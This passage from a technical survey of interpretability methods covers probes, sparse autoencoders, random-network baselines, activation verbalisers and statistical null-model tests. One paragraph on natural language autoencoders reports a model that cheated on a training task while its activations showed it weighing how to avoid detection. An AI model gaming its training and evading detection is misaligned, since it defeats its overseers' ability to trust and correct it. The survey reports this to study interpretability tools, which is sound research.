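Emneby and colleagues changed the activations along the fitted directions and checked whether the network's predictions changed as the new belief required.

| Method | Error of decoded beliefs | Error of predictions after the change |
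|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions chosen for their effect on the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe without a penalty recovered the triangle almost perfectly, but moving the activations along its directions had almost no effect. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight. Testing the probe on new inputs would not have revealed the fault, because it still decoded them about ten times as accurately as the penalised probe.

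The fractal can still come mostly from large components rather than rounding errors, even when the probe gives the rounding errors far more weight. Suppose a label has a standard deviation of 1. One component has a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.98 with the label, and another has a standard deviation of 0.00001 and a correlation of 0.1. Their weights are 0.33 and 10,000, so the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the second. But the first accounts for 96 per cent of the label's variance and the second for 1 per cent, so the first produces nearly all of the picture. The huge weight does matter for interventions, because a step of only 0.0001 along the probe's direction changes the probe's reading by 1 but has almost no effect on the network.

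The published errors suggest that something similar happened with the fractal. Each belief coordinate has a variance of 0.13 after a single token, and longer inputs can only increase it. The penalised probe, whose directions do affect the output, has an error of 0.004. This leaves at most 3 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the probe recovers most of the arrangement. But its triangle is visibly distorted, so the sharpness of the original picture depends partly on components too faint to affect the network's output.

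For two groups, a very large penalty turns the probe into the difference of means, because only the covariance still affects the direction. Emneby and colleagues found that the best penalty lay between the extremes, and recommend choosing it by the effect of interventions rather than by accuracy. They repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 people's names and birth years. This time, testing on new names did reveal the problem with the unpenalised probe, whose error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Even the penalised probe gave only partial control. Swapping its component between two people roughly halved the error in the predicted decade, while swapping the unpenalised probe's component had no effect.

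Dai and colleagues keep only the largest principal components before fitting a probe, which also prevents the probe from relying on very faint ones. They still found information in early layers that later layers bypassed, so even strong components may go unused. Balcells and colleagues saw clearer effects when they replaced beliefs in their language models. The predictions moved towards those for the new belief, and a random belief did not produce the same shift. But every belief includes the next-token probabilities, and changing these may have been enough to cause the shift.

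In ordinary text, nobody can calculate the true beliefs, so there is no target to fit. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes among groups of learned features instead. It warns that such a group can form a triangle merely because its features cover different parts of one shared variable. Only one of its candidates passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

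## Sparse features and amplified hidden states in language models

A probe needs labels, so it can find only properties a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels, and researchers then work out what each direction means from the texts that activate it most. Other methods ask a language model to describe a hidden state in words, and one of them first scales up part of the state to bring out faint content. These descriptions can sound convincing even if the network never learned what they describe.

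### Separating overlapping patterns

A hidden state may hold more patterns than it has units, because patterns can share units as long as few of them are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation vector x as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is the direction of one feature and most of the strengths a are zero.

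A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions and strengths. Its encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

which gives one number, called a latent, for each learned direction. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the learned directions. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the latents),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty.

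Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations (x₁, x₂). The feature "French" has the direction (1, 0) and the feature "cooking" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). An English recipe with a cooking strength of 5 produces the activations (3, 4). Projecting these onto the French direction gives 3, although the text contains no French. An encoder corrects for the overlap if it computes z₁ = x₁ − 0.75x₂ for French and z₂ = 1.25x₂ for cooking, which gives 0 and 5 for this recipe.

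| Text | Activations | French latent | Cooking latent | Sum of latents | Sum if the directions were the units themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French news | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| English recipe | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| French recipe | (8, 4) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 12 |

An autoencoder that used the two units as its directions would also reconstruct all three texts perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty favours the French and cooking directions.

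The penalty also removes faint patterns. If a single feature of strength a is active and the decoder has the right direction, the best value for the latent is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 5 becomes 4.5 and a strength of 0.4 disappears. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest latents, which also discards weak ones.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on hidden states of 2,304 numbers from the language model Gemma-2-2B. To test whether such training recovers the right features, they also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real text. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only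 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent.

This test was hard because it had one active feature for every 5 dimensions, whereas the Gemma autoencoders used one active latent for every 7 to 29 dimensions. But the artificial features were independent of each other, which Korznikov and colleagues think made the task easier than it is with real activations. Still, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong directions.

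### The texts that activate a latent most

The usual display for a latent shows the ten or twenty passages in which it was most active, with each token coloured by the latent's value. The strongest colour normally stands for that latent's own maximum, so a latent that never exceeds 0.5 looks as vivid as one that reaches 50. The same happens when activation maps are scaled separately.

Showing only the passages with the strongest activations hides even more. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes these displays, computed one for a latent of GPT-2 Small from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. If a latent is active on 1 per cent of those tokens, a display of twenty passages with one active token each shows 20 of roughly 31,000 activations. The weaker activations could occur on text about something else.

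Language models often write the explanations of sparse latents. For the same GPT-2 latent, one model's explanation is "phrases with the word 'amped' or related variations", which describes a word, and another's is "words associated with heightened intensity or energy", which describes an idea. Passages that all contain "amped" would fit both explanations, so someone would have to test the latent on texts that express intensity in other words to distinguish them.

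Researchers usually score an explanation by giving it to another language model, which predicts whether the latent is active in a set of texts. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 texts that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 random texts that did not. Including weak activations is better than using only the texts that activate the latent most strongly. But random texts rarely contain anything similar to what the explanation describes, so an explanation that is too broad can still score well. If a latent responds only to the word "small", for example, the explanation "adjectives of size" could get a high score because few of the random texts would contain "large" or "tiny".

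### One unit with several meanings

The top passages also depend on which texts the researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated units in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Unit 221 had a clear meaning on each of three datasets, but never the same one:

- Among questions from the website Quora, its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
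- Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event.
- Among sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of 25 units and for 82 per cent of 33 random directions, but in only 14 per cent of 29 sets of random sentences. The annotators were therefore not just imagining the patterns. But random directions produced them about as often as units did, so a clear theme is no evidence that a unit has a special role. Across four datasets, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

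Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the furthest sentences in any direction differ from one dataset to the next. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the furthest sentences are often close to each other and share a theme. Finally, some annotators see more patterns than others, with averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

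The evidence for the second explanation is weaker than the evidence for the first. A simple linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy, which supports the first explanation. To test the second, closeness, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how well the distances among a direction's top sentences matched the distances to their nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are so low that closeness probably explains only part of the effect.

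Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by a unit's activation, divided them into five equal groups and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of pairs of units and words showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. The trend appeared in all four datasets for 1.9 per cent of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce, but most trends did not carry over.

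Searching a mixed collection of texts should make the illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) searched such a collection for units associated with predicting a particular next token, and the prompts that activated each unit most strongly always came from at least two kinds of source. The paper argues that these units are also more likely to behave consistently, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

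### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Since random directions in a trained network can look meaningful, a random network might produce meaningful-looking latents too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

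| Version | Weights | Embeddings | Explanation scores in the largest model | Variety of tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | High | Increases with depth |
| Randomised except embeddings | Random | Learned | Similar to trained | Low |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random, fixed for each token | Similar to trained | Low |
| Before training | Original starting values | Original starting values | Similar to trained | Low |
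| Control | Learned | New random numbers every time a token occurs | Near chance | High |

Each weight matrix in a trained model was randomised by drawing new values from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the original. This keeps the overall size of the weights but removes what the model learned in training.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per autoencoder. Given texts with certain tokens marked, it then used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. The ROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models. Training the autoencoders of two smaller models on ten times as much text gave similar results.

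The explanation score also seems insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. In the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues tried autoencoders with only twice as many latents as the hidden state has units, and allowed only four latents to be active at once. These autoencoders were clearly worse at reconstruction than the normal ones but had similar explanation scores.

A different measure did separate trained from random networks. For each latent, let pₜ be the share of its total activation in the top passages that falls on token t. The entropy is

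H = −(the sum of pₜ log₂ pₜ over all tokens).

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy increased in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if latents there respond to ideas that many words can express, but it tended to stay low in random networks. High entropy alone does not show that a latent responds to such an idea, because the control had high entropy too. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

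The explanation scores do not capture that one latent from an untrained network responds to the token "trainers" whatever the word means. Its top three passages were about tennis trainers, devices for practising tasks, and Asics running shoes, with activations of 13.1, 13.1 and 13.0. The automatic explanation mentioned people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations, but not shoes. A latent from a randomised network responded to "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

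### Sparse structure in the input

These latents need not be errors by the autoencoder, because text has sparse structure before any network processes it. Most words are absent from most passages, and each token has its own embedding. If an input is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + … + aₘ(Wfₘ).

The directions change but the strengths stay the same, so most are still zero. An autoencoder trained on the output can therefore find features that were already in the input. This also explains the control, where a token has a new random embedding every time it occurs, so the network receives nothing consistent to preserve.

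Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks may make their inputs sparser. When they passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLUs, the output was easy to describe with few latents, even when the input was structureless noise. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in random transformers.

The latents that an autoencoder finds in a random transformer reflect structure that is present in the activations but not learned. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders can find more in trained networks. They cite work from 2024 in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. This may be because useful ideas in chess, such as a fork, do not correspond to rare tokens as ideas in text often do, so the input contains less structure for a random network to preserve.

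### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

A random transformer tests whether training the language model matters. To test whether the autoencoder has to learn its directions, Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine which texts activate each latent.

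| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.58 | up to 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.60 | about 0.65 | 0.63 |

The numbers come from two types of autoencoder and slightly different settings, so small differences between rows mean little. Concept detection measures how well one latent predicts a label such as a topic. In the editing test, the researchers copied latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the city's language.

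The explanation scores were 0.88 with the nearly fixed decoder and 0.90 after full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. This conclusion is convincing for concept detection, because the test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and some will match any concept by chance.

The case is weaker for the other measures because training can still shift a nearly fixed direction substantially. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any other direction that training pushes it towards. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The fully fixed versions, which are a stricter comparison, did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. With a fixed encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents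 had an explanation score above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They also cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features, so a single autoencoder's list of latents is not the only possible description of a layer.

### Amplifying part of a hidden state

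A researcher can also use the language model itself to describe a hidden state. Patchscopes, a 2024 method, replaces the hidden state for X in a prompt such as "The meaning of X is:" with a hidden state from another text. The model then continues the prompt. This often gives a sensible description of a complete hidden state, but rarely of the part that a single MLP contributes.

Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, suggest that the features in an MLP's output are too weak for the model to put into words. They therefore insert

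α × (MLP output),

where α is a multiplier above 1. Their main example is the token "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales". The unamplified MLP output produced the description "Tesla, Car Company", and the amplified one "Royalty Title of a Woman". After the model had added the MLP output to the hidden state, the description was "British Princess". Jacobi and Niv interpret this as a sum, in which "Wales" plus a woman's royal title gives a British princess.

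The multiplication, like stretching the contrast of an activation map, does not improve the signal-to-noise ratio, but it can still change the description. Each layer usually normalises the length of the vector it reads before computing what to add to the hidden state. Suppose the inserted vector has length 1 and the next layer adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The cosine between the result and the inserted vector is then 0.32. If the inserted vector is first multiplied by α = 9, the layer still adds the same vector because of the normalisation, but the cosine rises to 0.95. A large multiplier therefore keeps the additions of later layers from outweighing the inserted vector, whether it contains a faint feature or only noise.

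The description depends heavily on the multiplier. For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", a multiplier of 3 gave "Chemical Compound", 9 gave "Rock band" and 12 gave "Band from California". Jacobi and Niv tried 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and values in between. Their software selects the best multiplier using a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and they counted a score of 0.3 as a success. They do not state which text the description is compared with. If it is a correct description of the person or band, the software uses the answer to select the multiplier.

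Jacobi and Niv report many more successes with Superscopes than with plain Patchscopes across seven layers. Patchscopes is equivalent to using no amplification (α = 1), so it had one attempt, while Superscopes had at least six, including that one. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 47 per cent of the time. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from amplification and how much from the extra attempts.

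They also don't report a control that would rule out choosing the most pleasing output. One could apply the same multipliers to random vectors of equal length, or to MLP outputs from unrelated prompts, and score the descriptions against the original answer. One could also choose one multiplier on some prompts and use it unchanged on others.

Some of the descriptions are so specific that a random vector would be very unlikely to produce them. For the token "Future" in "Back to the Future", the amplified MLP output from layer 1 gave "1985 film, Mart", where "Mart" is apparently the start of the hero's name, Marty McFly. The amplified vector probably contains enough information to identify the title, but the model that writes the description could have added the year and the name from its training data.

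### The hidden state or the reading model's own knowledge

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this problem directly in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call the model under study the target and the model that describes its activations the verbaliser. They examined Patchscopes and LIT, which trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

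The first test used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, the verbaliser's base model received the original text and the question, but no activations. With the language model Llama 3.1, the baseline averaged 64 per cent correct, the same as LIT and well above the 38 per cent for Patchscopes. With Ministral it reached 68 per cent, compared with 61 for LIT and 27 for Patchscopes. A correct answer to these questions is therefore no evidence that the verbaliser has extracted anything from the activations beyond what is in the text.

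Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations of one layer. An ordinary language model given only the reconstruction also answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly on average. A verbaliser could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering with information from its own training.

For a harder test, they trained the target on biographies of invented people, which gave it facts a verbaliser could not already have. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six questions about details such as a person's country and favourite food.

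| Facts | Learned by | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the person's name | Target | 23 | 33 | 15 |
| Shuffled among the people | Target | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Invented names and answers | Target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented names and answers | Target and verbaliser | 35 | 24 | not tested |
| Invented names and answers | Verbaliser | 37 | 27 | not tested |

The verbalisers did best when the name suggested the answer, and failed completely when the answers were invented. After Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on the invented facts, it answered some questions correctly, but no more often when the target had also been trained on those facts than when it hadn't. This is strong evidence that the answers came mainly from the verbaliser.

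The exact percentages are harder to interpret. With a trained verbaliser, each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would be right at least 10 per cent of the time. Patchscopes produces one output for each layer of the verbaliser and counts as correct if any of them contains the answer.

Verbalisers may still be able to read facts from a hidden state, despite the zeros. Li and colleagues used activations from the first 15 layers, and the target may not have retrieved the facts by then. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25 per cent accuracy, so the facts may have been hard to read by any method. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger verbalisers might do better.

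Li and colleagues do not reject verbalisation, but they ask for tests in which the target model has information that the verbaliser lacks. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) uses such a test. The target has learned a secret word that never appears in its output, and an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations, has to name it. The oracle does not indicate how certain it is. Scoring every word on a prepared list of candidates gave the highest accuracy for all four oracles, and the most useful measure of confidence. This method also requires researchers to list the possible answers in advance, so they can't choose whichever description sounds best.

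Even a correct reading of a model's activations may reveal little more than asking the model directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an informal test in which a model's summary of a film contained three errors among fourteen facts. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of those were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions, without using its activations, worked about as well.

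In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, one copy of the model describes an activation vector in words and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description, much as a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that independent methods supported the case studies' findings. Software agents that used the descriptions also outperformed agents without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

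A description can contain false statements even when it reconstructs the activation well, since a false detail may add little error if the rebuilt vector still points in roughly the right direction. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer. It also reports that the model's output changed when an edited description was used to alter the activations, which is causal evidence for those particular examples. An unreviewed forum post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, claims that the original method mostly confabulates, but its full paper is still in preparation.

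## Tests that separate real structure from artefacts

A description, cluster or heat map can look convincing even when it comes from a network that has learned nothing. One check is to apply the same method to such a network, or another null model, and compare the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for these comparisons.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

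In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, separately for each voxel, one of the small blocks that make up a scan. They looked for differences with a p-value below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports significant voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column.

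A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance. Bennett and colleagues counted only groups of at least three neighbouring voxels, but they had also smoothed the scan, which makes noise form clumps. When they corrected for the number of voxels, nothing significant remained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on a version of BERT whose weights had all been replaced with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence, took the principal components and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment from the activations better than chance.

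These two findings have different causes. The researchers deliberately left the correlations uncorrected, and about one in twenty would pass the threshold even if the activations were unrelated to sentiment. Standard statistical corrections deal with this kind of estimation error. The probe's success is probably real, because even a random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, and averaging over a sentence preserves some of that difference. But it doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

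The paper describes non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, as a deeper problem. Unlike estimation error, it doesn't shrink with more data. For instance, rerunning t-SNE cannot show how far apart two clusters really are.

The paper also answers several alternative views:

- **Better methods will solve the problem.** It replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time.
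- **A network implements one true algorithm.** Even if it does, researchers need evidence that singles the algorithm out.
- **Researchers should prefer the simplest explanation.** Several explanations may be equally simple.
- **Explanations are descriptive statistics and need no causal theory.** This works for claims about correlations, but not for the claim that a component carries out a particular step.
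- **Explanations only need to be useful.** A test of usefulness can still produce false findings if it lacks a null model or a measure of uncertainty.

The last reply is fair, but testing usefulness against a good baseline already does much of what the paper recommends. The paper exempts exploratory work, and many activation pictures are exploratory until someone presents them as findings.

### Choosing a null model

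Each null model removes something different, so researchers have to choose one that matches their claim.

| Null model | What a better score than the null supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations contain information about the labels (present) | A random network may pass too |
| Random weights throughout | Training contributed to the result (learned) | The trained network may differ for an unrelated reason, such as massive activations |
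| Random layers with trained embeddings | Training the layers contributed something beyond the embeddings (learned) | Random layers may destroy information that the embeddings contained |
| One block reset to random weights | What that block learned contributes to the pattern (learned) | Later blocks receive activations unlike those they had in training |
| Randomly rotated activations | The pattern depends on individual units (present) | Many methods give the same result after a rotation |

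Rotating activation vectors preserves the distances and angles between them, so it doesn't change a principal component plot or the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe. It is useful for checking whether single units are more meaningful than random directions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 versions with random weights. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

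The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Each probe took 768 activations as input but was trained on only 900 sentences, so its weights may have been too noisy to reveal a difference.

In a third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia language model's embeddings of their names, with an R² of about 0.45. When the embeddings were passed through layers with random weights, the R² fell to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers scored higher than the random ones, and the paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in the embeddings. That conclusion also requires the trained layers to score above 0.45, because a layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random layers while containing less readable information than the embeddings.

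### P-values and the number of tests

Suppose a researcher computes the same score for the real network and for B null networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + the number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If the real network were no different from the B null networks, its score would be equally likely to rank anywhere among all B + 1 scores. With 100 null networks, three of which score at least as high as the real one, p = 4/101 = 0.04. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.05 for 19 null networks and 0.0099 for 100. The paper says full randomisation leaves no dead-salmon artefacts, but a threshold of 0.05 still allows a false finding in up to one test in twenty.

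The number of false findings grows with the number of tests. The 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 have 9,216 units in total. At a threshold of 0.05, about 461 of them would look significant by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 9,216 units, the threshold becomes 0.0000054, and reaching a p-value that small takes at least 184,319 null networks. Even for 12 layers, the corrected threshold is 0.0042, so no result could be significant with only 100 null networks.

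A method that needs less computation records only the highest score in each null network, over all units and layers. A unit in the real network is significant at the 0.05 level if its score exceeds the highest score from each of 19 null networks. This corrects for the search over units, however many there are. The method works best when scores are comparable between layers, because otherwise one noisy layer can determine the threshold for every layer.

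Bennett and colleagues also discuss controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The usual procedure sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

the kth p-value ≤ 0.05 × k/m.

For 12 layers and a false discovery rate of 0.05, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/12. It then accepts the k smallest p-values as significant. If three layers have a p-value of 0.0099, all three pass, because the limit for k = 3 is 0.0125. If only two have that value and the others are large, neither passes, because the limit for k = 2 is about 0.0083. Bennett and colleagues consider the Bonferroni correction too strict for brain scans because neighbouring voxels have similar signals. Neighbouring layers probably have similar signals too, since each layer adds to the hidden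 state it receives.

These corrections cover only the tests the researcher counts. Someone who tries five clipping limits and four projections before finding a striking picture has searched much more widely than the final analysis accounts for.

### Line-ups

Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, propose a test for patterns that nobody specified in advance. As in a police line-up, a viewer who hasn't seen the real plot looks at 20 plots in random order, 19 of which show null data, and picks the one that stands out. If the real data have no more structure than the null data, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot.

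Analysts do not need to list the possible patterns beforehand, because the viewer can respond to any of them in the null plots too. Viewers also describe what they saw, so analysts can tell which feature led to the choice. In a related exercise named after the Rorschach inkblot test, analysts first look at null plots to learn how much apparent structure chance produces.

Several viewers can give stronger evidence. If five viewers guess independently, the chance that at least two pick the real plot is

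1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.023,

and the chance that all five do is 1 in 3.2 million. But people tend to notice the same things. If all five would always choose the most striking plot, showing them the same 20 plots gives no more evidence than asking one person, and the chance remains 1 in 20. Giving each viewer 19 new null plots reduces it to 1 in 96, because the real plot then has to be more striking than 95 null plots.

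*Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) has the example closest to a heat map. It shows six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, five of them simulated with no relationship between neighbouring areas. If a viewer picked the real map, that would be weak evidence that the deaths have some spatial pattern, since a guess is right one time in six. It would not show that a particular cluster is real.

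Bolukbasi and colleagues' blind test of BERT's top-activating sentences was similar to a line-up, but their annotators judged each set of sentences separately. A full line-up could mix one activation map from a trained network with 19 maps of the same photograph from random networks, all processed in the same way. If a viewer picked out the trained network's map, that would be evidence that training contributed to it. But the viewer might have picked it because of a bright patch in the sky rather than the shape that interested the researcher.

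The null maps must also be realistic. If the researcher made them by shuffling the cells of the real map, almost any smooth map would stand out from them, even smoothed noise.

### Planted patterns and held-out data

Null models measure false alarms, while planted patterns measure how often a method misses a pattern that is present. Examples of planted patterns are De Santis and colleagues' tags in photographs and the artificial lesions in X-rays. Planted patterns test the method, so they don't directly support any claim about a particular network. They make negative results easier to interpret, because a failure to find a pattern means little if the method also misses a planted one of the same size. But planted patterns are often cleaner than real ones, so a method may do better on them than in practice.

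Testing a pattern on held-out data guards against false positives that arise from selecting and testing it on the same inputs. Suppose a researcher correlates each of 768 noise-only units with a label, using 100 inputs, and keeps the unit with the highest correlation. That correlation will typically be about 0.3. Across new sets of 100 inputs, the same unit's correlation will average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

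A pattern that reappears in held-out data is probably present in the activations, but this doesn't show that the network learned it or uses it. The sentiment probe passed this test even on a BERT with random weights. The held-out inputs may also contain the same irrelevant clue as the original inputs, such as a recurring word. And if a researcher keeps adjusting the method until the held-out result looks good, those data no longer provide an independent test.

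*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) treats predicting a model's response to unseen inputs as the aim of interpretation. This test is demanding, particularly if the new inputs differ from the old ones. However, a pattern that doesn't affect the output can still predict it well if it accompanies the cause.

### Regions chosen from the map

A researcher can't use held-out data to test a bright region in a single input's saliency map, because another input would produce a different map. An ordinary test on the same input is biased because the researcher chose the region for its brightness.

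Selective inference corrects a p-value for how the researcher chose what to test. Suppose the noise in a map has a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher tests only cells with values above 2. An ordinary one-sided test of a cell at 2.5 gives p = 0.006. But 27 per cent of noise cells above 2 are also above 2.5, so the correct p-value is 0.27. A cell at 4 would still be significant after the correction, with p = 0.0014.

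In *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to networks that process data arranged as linked nodes. In their experiments, they test whether the average input differs between the salient region (nodes with a saliency above 0.7) and the comparison region (nodes with a saliency of 0.3 or below).

The method varies this difference while keeping the rest of the input fixed, and finds all the values for which the network would have selected the same two regions. It can do this exactly because a network of sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear. The p-value is

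p = P(|Z| > |z| given that Z is one of those values),

where z is the observed difference in standard deviations and Z has a standard normal distribution.

Nishino and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 graphs of pure noise for each setting. The ordinary test gave too many false positives, while the selective test kept the rate at about 5 per cent. A Bonferroni correction must account for every possible choice of regions. Each node can be in the salient region, the comparison region or neither, so 256 nodes allow 3²⁵⁶ choices, or about 10¹²². This correction produced almost no false positives, but it detected fewer planted signals than the selective test.

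The method assumes that the noise is normally distributed, although it held up fairly well in experiments with other kinds of noise. It is also hard to apply to networks that aren't piecewise linear. More importantly, the test concerns the input, not the activations. A network with random weights could pass if its map highlighted an unusual part of the input, as a map that copies the edges of a photograph might. A significant result therefore doesn't establish that the network learned the pattern or uses it.

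### Interventions

Showing that a network uses a pattern requires an intervention, so none of the tests described so far can do it. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that even the right type of evidence may not lead to a unique answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1, and units A and B both copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1.

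| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing unit A or unit B alone doesn't change the output, which could suggest that neither matters. A search for the smallest part that reproduces the output could return either unit, and more data would not settle which. Setting each unit to 1 when the input is 0 shows that both affect the output. In a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions would reveal this kind of backup.

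*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) combined null models with interventions to study latent reasoning models. These models feed a hidden state, which researchers call a latent thought, back in as the next input instead of writing out every intermediate step.

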